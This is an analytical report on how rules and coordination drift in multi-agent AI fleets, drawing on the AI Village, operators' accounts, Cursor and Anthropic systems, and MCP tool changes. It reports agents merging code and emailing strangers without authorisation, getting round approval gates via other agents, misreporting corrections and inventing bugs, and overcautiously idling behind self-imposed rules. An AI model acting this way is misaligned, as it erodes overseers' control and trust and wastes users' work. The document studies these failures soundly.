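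The same story led Opus 4.5 to doubt its own actions. On 7 August it found a message in its account that passed on a request to send the money to the lender. Opus 4.5 had written the message the day before, but it contradicted what the group now believed, so Opus 4.5 wondered whether someone had hacked or impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted the supposed impersonation as further evidence of the campaign.

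The sequence is well documented, but the claim that GLM-5.2's warning changed Opus 4.6's mind is the observer's inference. The break-in was real and might have been enough to change it without the warning. The case does show that models newer than those of 2025 also made such errors.

### One correction over time

Gemini 2.5 Pro has been in the Village since April 2025, so it provides the longest record of what happens to a correction. It often misclicks and blames the software. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz) describes how it compiled a list of named bugs and "systemic hostility". The Claude agents, which usually trust their colleagues, sometimes came to believe that the environment was broken and stopped attempting tasks.

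On 9 December 2025 (day 252), Binksmith told the agents that most of these problems were their own errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded this in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation" and wrote that its catalogue had been based on its own mistakes. But it repeated the pattern at a chess tournament, where it reported "game-breaking bugs" to the help desk and withdrew. Binksmith also corrected Gemini 3 Pro, but after a test failed to reproduce the bugs, the agent recorded that it had debunked them itself and left out his intervention.

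By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that a hostile adversary was operating through its computer and blocking its network. On 22 June the staff asked all the other agents to help it, while staying true to what they thought was "logical and real". AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) gives the kickoff message and a machine-written account of the day. Gemini wanted to dismantle its firewall, but the other agents urged it to leave the firewall alone and run simple checks first, such as fetching a web page and simulating a software installation. Both checks worked, and Gemini announced that it was "formally retracting" the theory.

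*Saving Gemini*, written by an AI Village staff member, puts the time from the start of the conversation to the breakthrough at nine minutes. The machine-written account puts the retraction just over an hour after the kickoff message and the whole recovery at about three hours. These accounts may cover different periods, since the machine-written one includes the installation work that followed.

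The correction was in Gemini's memory at the end of the day and was still there a week later. Gemini also accepted the Village's goals again instead of fighting its adversary. But Gemini worked no better than before, and now attributed its difficulties to bugs.

AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an agent profile that Claude Sonnet 5.5 updated in November 2026, says the retraction "didn't hold for long". It gives no date and does not specify whether the agent's belief in the adversary returned or only its habit of blaming the environment. The profile and the staff's account could both be right if the belief lapsed after the first week, or if the profile refers to the habit.

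The habit continued. According to the profile, Gemini later reported that a website's search function was "completely broken" and then conceded that its testing had been flawed. It twice misread a command and wrongly concluded that all its code repositories had vanished. It also announced that someone had published an unauthorised version of its fiction, but that version turned out to be its own work.

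In one afternoon, the other agents removed much of the accumulated deviation (d in the earlier equation), but they did little about e, the deviation that each step adds. Gemini kept misclicking, and each misclick gave it something new to explain. A lasting fix would probably have to reduce the misclicks or make Gemini test its explanations routinely. The other agents had prompted the decisive checks in June, and according to the profile, Gemini still tends to blame its tools before checking them.

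AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page lists a guest post whose title presents Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case study of "compounding misalignment". Tekofsky had already asked whether the problem compounded, with old memories making new errors more likely. During a merchandise competition in 2025, Gemini recorded repeated interface errors in its memory, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a bug too. A fresh copy of the same model might or might not have developed the same pattern.

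### What one Village can establish

Researchers can't answer that question from the Village, because it normally has only one instance of each model, with one memory. A comparison would need several copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, some with the accumulated memory and some without. Tekofsky describes the Village's findings as "existence proofs" rather than controlled measurements. They are good evidence that a group of agents can adopt an imaginary list, but they don't show how often this would happen in other groups.

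In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, the staff added a second Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a different harness, and over four months they noticed no major difference in competence. This is some reassurance that the Village's own harness does not make its agents unusually weak, but the staff were not comparing what the two agents remembered or believed.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret because new models arrived, the working day grew longer, the goals changed almost weekly and the staff kept revising the harness. The agents' situation also differs from that of a commercial fleet. As *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* points out, nobody rewards or selects these agents for succeeding at their goals, and they probably know this.

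Much of what outsiders know about the Village comes from incidents that someone found striking enough to write up, and Binksmith acknowledges that the staff notice only a fraction of what happens. The daily summaries don't make up for this, because the model that writes them has no access to the agents' computer sessions. One summary on AI Digest's timeline reports "zero responses" from the charities to the poverty campaign, although Heifer had replied twice. An agent's visible reasoning may also be misleading. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate model rewrites the two Gemini agents' reasoning before observers see it.

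Researchers can now check many of these accounts against the original records. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which is available on request, contains about 165,000 memory entries, 123,000 chat messages and 1.14 million steps of computer use. A log of changes to the harness helps researchers separate changes in the agents from changes in the software around them. The documentation warns users to treat agents' reports as claims and to check them against the screenshots.

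AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (about 0.06%) in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. This suggests that deliberate invention explains few of the Village's false claims, although an agent can deceive without stating an intention. According to the profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro, other agents agreed to 97% of its 155 requests, and it agreed to 96% of the 450 it received. Agents that so rarely refuse requests may also rarely question each other's claims, although agreeing to do a task is different from accepting a claim.

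The memory entries should make it possible to measure how long a shared belief lasts, which none of these counts does. A researcher could record when each agent first noted that Heifer had validated the tool, whether it had seen the claim in chat beforehand, and when the claim left its memory. The same method could show whether and when Gemini's retraction disappeared. AI Digest advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who want to analyse the data.

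## New models, new tools and agreed rules in the AI Village

In the Village's first two months, the staff mostly replaced agents one for one. On AI Digest's timeline, o3 replaced o1 on 16 April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight days later. Since August 2025, most new agents have joined without replacing another. The staff add each new frontier model from a leading developer and rarely remove an old one because, as Binksmith explains, they want to see what culture emerges and whether it changes over months. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a profile of an agent that joined in September 2026, charts 38 agents.

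Sometimes an agent leaves because a company shuts its model down. Grok 4 left because it couldn't work out the harness's function calls, and o3 left because it had spread false information for months. Gemini 3 Pro left on 9 March 2026, the day Gemini 3.1 Pro joined, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*.

A Village newcomer builds its own memory instead of inheriting one, so even that last case was not a model swap. The newcomer's predecessor usually stays on as a separate agent. The Village can therefore show whether newcomers pick up habits from colleagues, but offers little evidence on whether a new model keeps the habits it finds in an inherited memory. Tekofsky notes that retired agents can also return with their memory intact. A returning agent would have the same model and memory as before, but its notes would describe the colleagues and rules from when it left.

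### Two rooms

The split into two chat rooms affects whom a newcomer can learn from. A leading new model joins the other developers' top models in #best, while the agents with the longest histories are in #rest. If the new model replaces its predecessor in #best, the two may never share a room, and the newcomer has to learn what its predecessor knew about working in the Village from other agents or from documents. The staff separated the rooms partly so that older models wouldn't distract the newest ones, but the newest models also hear less of what the older ones know as a result.

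Customs can develop in one room and stay there. In #rest, Claude Opus 4.5 produced hundreds of thousands of numbered "fragments", and other agents treated the count as an event. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes Opus 4.5 hiding a riddle in fragment 845,001. Gemini 3.1 Pro had tested games and raised money for charity in #best. After it moved to #rest, it began keeping a registry of other agents' milestones and spent days logging Opus 4.5's fragments, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. It seems to have taken up the new room's custom, although it also tends to do automated, repetitive work wherever it is.

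Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote most of these profiles, including the ones used below, and each carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. Each profile also shows the start of the agent's current memory, which is direct evidence of what the agent has written down, but what it wrote may be false.

### What newcomers take over

Some newcomers resist the group's habits. Claude Fable 5 declined nearly every framework, template and tracking scheme that other agents offered it, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*. The model posted its own checking habits instead, such as not calling a web page live until it had seen the page live.

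Claude Fable 5.1, assigned the goal of writing a paper on AI safety, chose to analyse 17 months of Village logs. It first reported that agents imitated their peers, but withdrew the finding because the effect disappeared once it added fixed effects, a statistical control for differences that stay constant, such as those between one agent and another. Agents that behave alike may have been alike from the start. Although Claude Fable 5.1 belonged to the group it studied, and other members reviewed the work, the withdrawal is a good reason not to assume that every shared habit comes from imitation.

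Newcomers have also had trouble knowing which agent they are. In November 2025 the Claude agents often mistook one another's actions for their own. Sonnet 4.5's search for a comment that was on Opus 4.5's blog was one example. Opus 4.1 also wrote a post answering a question that a reader had asked Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5, which had been in the Village for a month, published an introduction, apparently modelled on Opus 4.5's, saying it had just arrived. When an agent's memory mentions something Claude did, the agent has to use the model size and version number to tell whether it was that Claude, and these models did so unreliably.

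A year later the confusion had changed. The agents involved knew who they were, but people or other agents mixed them up. GPT-5.6 Luna, which joined in July 2026, was repeatedly confused with GPT-6 Luna, which joined later. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the older agent politely turning down invitations meant for the newer one. GPT-5.6 Terra likewise had to explain that it was not GPT-6.1 Terra. These mix-ups still matter for coordination, because a task or permission addressed to "Luna" can reach the wrong agent. An operator could avoid much of this by naming agents after their roles instead of their models.

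### The rule against unsolicited contact

The history of one rule shows how well different ways of imposing it worked. It began after the Claude agents tried to send roughly 300 emails in autumn 2025. In December the staff asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and the agents decided to send thank-you emails. Haiku 4.5 alone sent more than a hundred. One email, signed by Opus 4.5, thanked the programmer Rob Pike for his contributions to computing. The developer Simon Willison reported that Pike did not appreciate it. Other recipients also regarded the messages as spam.

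The staff then instructed the agents in their prompts not to send unsolicited messages to people. They later introduced a tool for requesting approval to send one. The agent specifies the recipient and the message, and the staff approve the request only if the message would substantially benefit the recipient. Agents don't need approval to answer someone who wrote to them first, or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

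This arrangement is less strict than a gate. The tool works only when an agent decides to use it, and if the staff deny a request, the harness prompts the agent not to go ahead. Binksmith mentions nothing that stops an agent from opening its email account and sending the message anyway. However, AI Digest's *GPT-5.4* mentions "quarantined" emails, which could mean that some software held them back, or only that a spam filter caught them.

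At least two agents broke the rule. Haiku 4.5 emailed well-known academics, including the philosopher David Chalmers, about a workshop it was planning. AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5* notes that it had no approval and was told to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro pitched stories to journalists during a charity fundraiser until an administrator reminded it that unsolicited outreach was forbidden. A person discovered the breach in both cases.

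Agents could also get around the limits on one account by having another agent post for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro posted on GitHub for several colleagues until an administrator told it to stop. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 refused similar requests when the approval allowed only the requesting agent to send the message. Naming the sender as well as the recipient in an approval gives other agents grounds to refuse, but a careless agent can still send the message.

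Other agents applied the rule too strictly. GPT-5.6 Luna's goal was to build relationships with AI agents outside the Village, the one group it could contact freely. It still asked for approval, posted one polite message to each of six projects, received no replies and never followed up. It then spent months waiting for permission. When it received automated messages about being idle, it answered that it was enforcing a "consent boundary". When Binksmith asked whether so much pausing was the best approach, it conceded that it might not be, but mostly kept waiting.

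An agent can also make a rule stricter when recording it in memory. On 3 November 2026, an administrator asked Gemini 3.1 Pro not to post on Twitter or do human outreach "during this time". Gemini copied the request into its memory accurately, but added underneath that its Twitter campaign was terminated and the methods behind it "permanently suspended". A later session that relied on Gemini's added wording would read the temporary ban as permanent.

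These cases don't show how much the approval tool added to the written instruction. None of the known breaches after the instruction comes near 300 emails, but the later goals often called for less outreach, and the agents ran on newer models. A monthly count of messages to strangers since the staff introduced the instruction, matched against approved requests, would settle the question. The Village's records of agents' actions should allow this.

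The evidence is better on where to put an instruction. In Fable 5.1's study, 1,574 automated reminders in the chat produced no lasting change, while a single edit to the standing prompt raised the use of comments marked with # from 0% to 78% in three days. On 18 and 19 August, GPT-5.6 Terra answered notices about its idleness dozens of times a day with nearly the same message and remained idle. This case is not quite comparable to the prompt edit, because adding a comment takes an agent almost no effort, while ending its idleness means finding something to do. Still, the overall pattern fits Chen's finding that rules in the system message last longer than rules an agent encounters elsewhere.

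### The agent census

On 11 November 2026 the staff asked the agents to take a census of the world's AI agents and put it on a live map. Each entry needed proof that the listed agent had been publicly active since 1 November. The agents kept their data in a shared repository on GitLab, a website for collaborative software projects. An agent filed a merge request to add or change an entry. A merge request is a proposed edit that others can review before someone merges it into the shared version.

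Some agents found candidates and others checked the evidence. Agents were not supposed to review their own finds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the "deployment writer", was to merge a request only with explicit authorisation that named the SHA of the version to be merged. An SHA is a short fingerprint that software computes from the contents of a file or a whole repository. If anyone edits the contents after the review, the fingerprint changes and no longer matches the authorisation. The agents used the same method for the map, keeping a list of approved records with each record's fingerprint, approver, time and a link to the review.

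Early on, four of Gemini's merge requests failed in a row, which held up the other agents, and the project's leaders required it to work in a review pair with Gemini 4 Argon. According to AI Digest, Gemini, as deployment writer, reviewed requests nobody had assigned to it and merged some without authorisation. It approved one after checking only three of its twelve items. GPT-6 Astra told it to stop several times, and each time Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction". It then announced that it had received the "GO" to publish, though the command had been addressed to another agent, and it admitted the error when shown the logs.

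On 18 November the staff made Claude Fable 5.2 the sole lead, with authority over every agent, including GPT-6 Astra. Two days later, in the Village's last working hour, Gemini began five sessions in a row titled "Proactive MR review". GPT-5.4 ended the same day with a note in its memory not to start any review or merge unless Fable 5.2 assigned it. The titles don't show what Gemini did in those sessions, and someone may have asked it to review. If nobody did, two agents in the same project were following opposite rules at the same time, and each had a written record that supported its own version of the rules.

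The account of the breaches comes from the machine-written profile, which does not give their dates or number. In its own memory, Gemini confirms the four failed requests and the imposed review, and describes them as a "crucible" that began its engineering career. The chat transcripts and GitLab history would show how often Gemini merged without authorisation and how long it kept each promise.

Whether this was coordination drift depends on how long Gemini kept to its role after each promise. If it did so for a few days and then slid back, an agreed practice decayed, but if it never did, it had a compliance problem from the start. The other agents mostly kept the rule. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, merged dozens of requests and attached the matching fingerprints as receipts, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7*. The practice therefore held overall, although Gemini repeatedly departed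 from it while in a sensitive position.

The careful agents made mistakes too. Opus 4.7 twice had to withdraw summaries it had linked to records without comparing the two. Haiku 4.5 accidentally approved entries it had helped to find. GPT-5.4 was authorised to make one upload but published a whole repository, which it acknowledged. Comparing fingerprints can reveal that an approval refers to an outdated version, but not that a reviewer checked too little, and it stops an unauthorised merge only if software makes the comparison before the merge goes through. Gemini's account could evidently merge without such a comparison. GitLab lets a project restrict who may merge, but that would not have helped much because merging was Gemini's job, and the project lacked a check that each merge had a valid authorisation.

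One agent also misrecorded an order from the lead. Fable 5.2 had told the agents that anyone she had not named was free to rest "for the day". Haiku 4.5 recorded this in its memory as a standing directive and still listed it as in force 186 sessions later. By then it was keeping a "Perfect Silence Record" with a count of violations, as if it had been required to rest. Its silence broke no rule, because Fable 5.2 had since released it again. But an agent that treats one day's permission to rest as a permanent duty may stay silent when the group needs it.

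Fable 5.1 guards against this by writing down who a note is for and when it expires. GPT-5.6 Terra does something similar. In December, its memory contained a reminder that an earlier goal was over and that it should not let that goal's habit of standing by control its current work.

### What agreement rates leave out

AI Digest also publishes figures on how agents respond to requests from others. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to 96% of 450 requests and followed through on 88%. By these figures, it is one of the more dependable agents in the Village.

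| Agent | Requests received | Agreed | Followed through | Conduct in the census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 450 | 96% | 88% | Merged and reviewed without authorisation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 427 | 97% | 91% | Accepted rulings; approved some of its own finds by accident |
| GPT-5.4 | 182 | 82% | 79% | Careful reviewer; exceeded one authorisation |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 98% | 98% | Checked dozens of requests; retracted one faulty approval |
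| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74 | 87% | 84% | Merged dozens of requests with receipts |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 48% | 50% | Careful reviewer |

Terra agreed to fewer than half of the requests it received, but AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* describes precise work by Terra in the census. For example, Terra found that ten posts offered as evidence came from the wrong agents. The 450 requests probably date from before the census, because the chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers 16 agents in #rest and GPT-6 Astra isn't among them.

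Even up-to-date figures might not reveal a breach like Gemini's. The "followed through" figure appears to be a share of all requests, not just those the agent agreed to. (Fable 5.1 agreed to 90% of ten requests and followed through on 80%, which is impossible if the second figure counts only the nine it agreed to.) For illustration (e), suppose five of Gemini's 450 requests were orders to stop merging, and it agreed to all five but obeyed none. It would have followed through on 396 requests, or 88%. If it had obeyed all five, it would have followed through on 401, or 89%, which is only one percentage point higher.

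A request to fix a file is complete once the file is fixed, but a promise not to merge without authorisation applies every time the agent has an opportunity to merge. Because an hour of good behaviour is enough to make that promise look fulfilled, a better measure would be the share of opportunities for an unauthorised merge in which the agent held back.

High agreement may even contribute to breaches. An agent that says yes to almost everything is likely to treat a command in the chat as meant for it, which is roughly what happened with the "GO". It will also promise to stop as readily as it accepts more work. Terra's reluctance might be more useful in a role that consists mainly of waiting for the right authorisation.

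### Tools and the division of labour

Changes in tools have altered who does what in the Village, sometimes without anyone deciding it. DeepSeek-V3.2, which joined in December 2025, was the first agent that could not process images. The staff gave it a command line and a script for email, and it has to ask other agents for help with anything that needs a screen. It also directs other agents the most in the #rest chart, at a net 1.0 requests an hour, compared with 0.3 for the next agent. Its dependence on others probably explains some of this, though several accounts say it also tends to take the lead.

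A broken tool can create a role as well. In summer and autumn 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was writing serial fiction, but its command line didn't work properly, so it pasted chapters into the chat. Claude Opus 4.8 typeset them, corrected the numbering and published them. The arrangement lasted for months and covered thousands of chapters, and nothing Gemini wrote reached the public without passing through another agent. In the census, Gemini worked from the command line and could merge directly, so the check that Opus 4.8 had provided was gone. Probably nobody had thought of it as a check, because it had begun as a workaround.

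Fable 5.1 found that agents across the group had gradually switched from clicking on screens to typing commands. This should reduce the misclicks that led to many false bug reports, but agents can also misread what a command returns. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to tell Gemini 2.5 Pro where to find repositories it thought had vanished.

Other changes have had less visible effects. Newcomers can use the chat history search tool to find agreements made before they arrived, if they think to use it. Some harness rules apply to only one family of models. The Gemini agents, for instance, receive an extra instruction never to make more than one tool call in a response. The other agents don't see it, so agents in the same room may be working under different rules without knowing it. This may have caused a disagreement in which GPT-5.1 corrected Gemini 3.1 Pro for replying to people, and Gemini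 insisted that its own prompt allowed this.

### A fixed trait or drift

Much of this could be explained more simply by the models' own traits than by drift. Gemini 2.5 Pro may just be bad at waiting. In its first months in the Village, it already posted "I will wait" hundreds of times in a row instead of waiting quietly, and according to its profile, it improvises when given a narrow role. Luna's and Terra's caution may likewise be a trait of the GPT-5.6 models, since the two joined on the same day with different goals and both ended up declining nearly everything.

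Gemini 3.8 Flash fits this pattern less easily. From September, its goal was to do as many jobs as possible for other agents. It began with real requests, then increasingly invented its own, and finished with a count of about 54,740 jobs that hardly anyone had asked for. When the census began and other agents reviewed its work, it returned to careful checking within days, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The model didn't change, so much of the difference must have come from the goal and the presence of reviewers.

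The two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses come closest to a test. They seemed about equally competent, but in the #rest chart the copy in the standard harness made 0.3 more requests an hour than it received, while the other copy received 0.2 more than it made. Something other than the model caused this difference, but with only one copy in each harness, it could be the harness, the memory or chance.

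To find out what caused Gemini's conduct in the census, researchers could rerun the project with three groups of agents. Two groups would be copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one starting with an empty memory and the other with the memory Gemini had on 11 November. The third would run on a different model and receive Gemini's memory, as in a model swap. All the agents would have the same role and authorisation rule for several weeks, and the researchers would record how often they merged without authorisation, as a share of their opportunities to do so.

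| If the cause is | Gemini, empty memory | Gemini, old memory | Different model, Gemini's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait of the model | Breaks the rule from the start | Breaks it about as often | Mostly keeps it |
| Habits stored in memory | Mostly keeps it | Breaks it from the start | Breaks it from the start |
| Drift during the project | Keeps it at first, then less and less | The same | Perhaps the same, at a different pace |

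The causes can also combine. A model with a weak tendency to act without permission might record each unauthorised merge as a success and so become more willing to try another. The copies with an empty memory would then start with few breaches and gradually catch up with the others. Only repeated measurement over the whole period would detect this, because an operator who tested a new agent for one afternoon would probably see it keep the rule.

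## Reports from teams that run agents in production

Few operators can stop work to run a controlled comparison like that, but those who often change models can see how well each one follows the same rule. Meiklejohn used his five configurations in turn in April 2026 while building Zabriskie, an app for people who follow live music: Claude Opus 4.6, the same model with a longer context window, Codex 5.3, Composer 2 and Claude Opus 4.7. He told every agent, in bold in his instruction file, not to treat the permit as optional. Codex 5.3, which filed its permit and test record at the first attempt, delivered a change in two commits (saved batches of edits). Composer 2's slowest change took 23 commits, only one of which contained the feature itself.

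The branch with 23 commits may be an outlier. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a 23-commit branch meant to repair the gate itself. If this is the same branch, it is a poor guide to how Composer 2 handled ordinary work.

The instruction could only influence what an agent chose to submit, while the gate prevented a merge without the permit. The gate also made up for a weakness in human review, since Meiklejohn admits he would have merged Composer 2's bare feature because it looked fine.

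Getting that far took a lot of repair. Agents skipped, broke or got around the gate nine times. One of his patches, a script, checked for the permit before any code left the agent's computer, but someone had to install it on each copy of the project. Like the AI Village's approval tool, it worked only if an agent chose to use it. Another patch locked everyone out, because each upload rewrote the test record and the gate then rejected the upload for containing an unsaved change.

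Then, during a concert, every page of the app went blank. The permits were in order and the tests had passed, but the tests checked the page while it was loading, and the crash came afterwards. Meiklejohn bypassed the gate to restore an earlier version because the gate would have added about ten minutes.

### Which rules are worth their cost

Meiklejohn explains in *The Tax on the Happy Path* (2026) why he removed the gate a week later. It had failed four of the last hundred runs, and the ordinary tests had caught the same problem each time. Each test record was valid only for one exact state of the code, so every open branch had to rerun its tests whenever another change was merged, up to five or six times in a busy week.

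The evidence that the gate added a lot of overhead is stronger than the evidence that it was useless, because a hundred runs is a small sample. If the gate caught something that other checks missed in 3% of runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such catch in a hundred runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The gate may also be part of the reason there were no violations, because an agent that has to declare which files it will change may be more likely to change only those files.

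He now tests a rule by asking whether it points to a specific past event and whether it adds work only when an agent takes the risky action. The gate failed both tests. His ban on database triggers, which are small programs that the database runs automatically when data changes, passes both. An agent had added triggers that stamped the current time on every edited row. When he later repaired some corrupted timestamps, each repair set off the triggers, and old posts reappeared in users' feeds as if someone had just edited them. The ban adds almost no work until an agent is about to write a trigger.

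These tests work better for prohibitions than for conventions. For example, a group can depend on the convention of claiming tasks in a chat, even though it takes a little effort every time and may not have started because of an accident. The first test also rules out precautions against failures that haven't happened yet.

Meiklejohn's experience is only indirect evidence about fleets. He compared similar rather than identical tasks, reviewed the work himself, and mostly used one model after another, so he could not see how agents on different models affect each other. But if an operator replaced the model behind half a fleet, the same difference could appear between agents in that fleet. Without a gate, some agents would file permits and others wouldn't, and anyone who used the permits to see which files were being changed would have an incomplete list.

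He also reports that his written rules have lasted through every configuration since, and he expects the next model to obey the ban on triggers. His observations cover only a few weeks, and he hasn't removed the rule to see whether a newer model would write a trigger without it.

### What broke in larger systems

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and assigns parts of it to subagents. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question, and agents distracted one another with constant updates. When the lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. The engineers had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools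 and sources, and clear boundaries. They also wrote guidelines for how many subagents to use for a question.

The team found that small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour unpredictably, so testing only the agent that has changed isn't enough. They used logs of each agent's decisions to trace failures, and saved checkpoints so that an agent could resume after an error instead of starting over. But the agents' searches are much shorter than the weeks over which a fleet's conventions might decay, and the report has no measurements of drift.

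Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents on single projects for up to several weeks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and *Towards self-driving codebases* describe a series of designs, most of which failed.

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equal agents claim tasks in a shared file, which they lock while editing | Agents forgot to release locks or edited without one; 20 agents did the work of one to three |
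| The same without locks; an edit fails if the file has changed since the agent read it | Agents still avoided large, difficult tasks |
| A planner, an executor, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not adapt |
| One executor plans and supervises continuously | It slept at random, did workers' jobs itself and announced completion too early |
| Planners divide the work among subplanners and isolated workers | Ran for a week without human intervention, with a steady rate of small errors |

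In the last design, each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't know about the others. When a worker finishes, it writes a hand-off for its planner that includes concerns and departures from the plan. Separating the workers removes most of the agreements they could drift from, but no worker can detect another breaking a rule, so the system depends more on its planners.

Cursor also took measures against drift in individual agents. Agents had to rewrite their notes frequently instead of adding to them, and their prompts included reminders and encouraged them to question assumptions. Lin says the system still needed periodic fresh starts. Cursor reports no comparison with agents that lacked these measures. Frequent rewriting can also lose facts that nobody repeats, as it did in AgingBench.

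Cursor once sent all work through an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. With hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, so the engineers removed it. Requiring every commit to be free of errors caused similar problems, because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake and interfered with one another's work. The engineers now accept some errors and suggest a final clean-up before release. Lin reports that the error rate stayed "small and constant", which is what the earlier drift equation predicts when corrections keep pace with new deviation. He gives no error counts, so readers can't check his claim.

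The main project was to build a web browser from scratch, but the agents departed from the instructions by using outside libraries they could have replaced with their own code. R&D World notes that the browser used Mozilla's Servo engine and an existing layout library. Lin attributes this to unclear instructions, and listing the forbidden libraries in a later run corrected it. A fleet can run for a week and produce software that departs from what its operator meant, and the fact that the software works can hide this.

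### Model updates from the operator's side

Operators who access a model through a provider's interface can usually pin it, which means requesting a fixed version by name. Pinning delays a model change until the operator chooses to make one or the provider retires the version. Every agent still on that version must switch by the retirement date, so an operator who waits may have to replace many agents at once. Starting early leaves time to replace them one by one and check their memories for the kind of loss seen in AgingBench.

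Pinning also depends on the provider serving the same model throughout. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked this by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) every hour for more than four months and comparing the probabilities each model assigned to its first token. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Fireworks had the most frequent changes, about 2.2 per endpoint per year.

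The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint and can detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return the necessary probabilities. The method also reacts to hardware or software changes that may not affect an agent's work. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes a method that needs only a model's text output. It repeatedly sends the model a fixed set of prompts and compares the answers over time. A team running a fleet of agents could include prompts describing situations where one of the fleet's own rules applies.

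An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the coding agent's quality to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March: old reasoning deleted after an hour's inactivity | A bug repeated the deletion every turn, making the agent forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
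| 16 April: prompt limited the length of messages | Coding quality fell; one evaluation showed a 3% drop | 20 April |

Operators who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Those who used Claude Code could have seen the model's behaviour change even if they had pinned the model.

The second change would be especially troublesome in a fleet, because an agent that waited more than an hour for another agent would lose its reasons for earlier decisions, while busy agents kept theirs. The operator would see only some agents become unreliable, even though all had the same model and instructions. The bug got through several code reviews and automated tests, and the engineers took more than a week to find its cause.

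After using a model daily for two months, Meiklejohn gave it up because it had begun to return half-finished work. If the model was Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, these changes may have caused part of what he took for a weakness in the model. Operators' comparisons of models are hard to interpret unless the operators also record the harness version.

### How a tool change reaches the next agent

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server gives the model each tool's name, description and list of fields. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of those with more than one version, 51% had changed what they advertised, and 41% had done so silently, for example by rewriting a description under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures don't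 capture changes to a tool's fields.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how tools changed in 515 servers with published histories. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or deprecated another 22.1%.

Illustration (f) follows one such change through three agents that handle refunds. A collector looks up the order, a checker sends any refund above €100 to a person for approval, and a payer refunds the order once the checker clears it. The shop's tool gives the amount in cents, so the checker compares it with 10,000. A customer asks for €120 back.

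| Change to the tool | Collector passes on | Checker | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | amount: 12000 | Asks a person | Waits |
| "amount" becomes "total"; checker requires "amount" | total: 12000 | Stops with an error | Receives nothing |
| "amount" becomes "total"; checker treats a missing amount as 0 | total: 12000 | Clears the refund | Pays without approval |
| "amount" is now in euros, as the new description explains | amount: 120 | Clears the refund | Pays without approval |

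In every row, the collector correctly reads the tool's current description and copies the result, but the checker never sees that description. In the last two rows, the approval rule has stopped working even though nobody forgot it or decided to break it.

The error in the second row is the least harmful outcome because someone will notice it. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites a separate experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values from tools far less often than explicit errors. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks between agents, describes how later agents can add to the damage by treating a wrong value as established and building a coherent account around it.

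Agents can lose field names when they delegate work, even when no tool has changed. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator described coding work to another agent in free text, and nothing required it to copy the field names exactly. In one group of 54 programs built this way, 29 broke the required format. When a single agent read the specification and wrote the code itself, only two programs failed this way, and in both cases the agent had never asked for the fields.

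### What tool changes cost

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 201 tasks, first with the original tools and then with tools that a model had revised over five rounds. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by only about 5%. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions lowered scores the most, while removing tools made little difference.

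In one task, an agent had found every train between Beijing and Shanghai by entering the city names. A revised tool description mentioned that the agent could look up station codes first. The agent then did so, searched between only two stations, and missed the other trains. The new description changed the agent's behavior even though the tool still accepted city names.

These agents started each task afresh and carried nothing over from the old tools, so the falls mainly show that the revised tools were harder to use. A fleet whose memory describes the old tools might do worse. A further test used real versions of 50 servers and found similar falls of 4% to 12%, but it compared current versions with older ones, and some of the difference may be because the older tools were less suited to the tasks.

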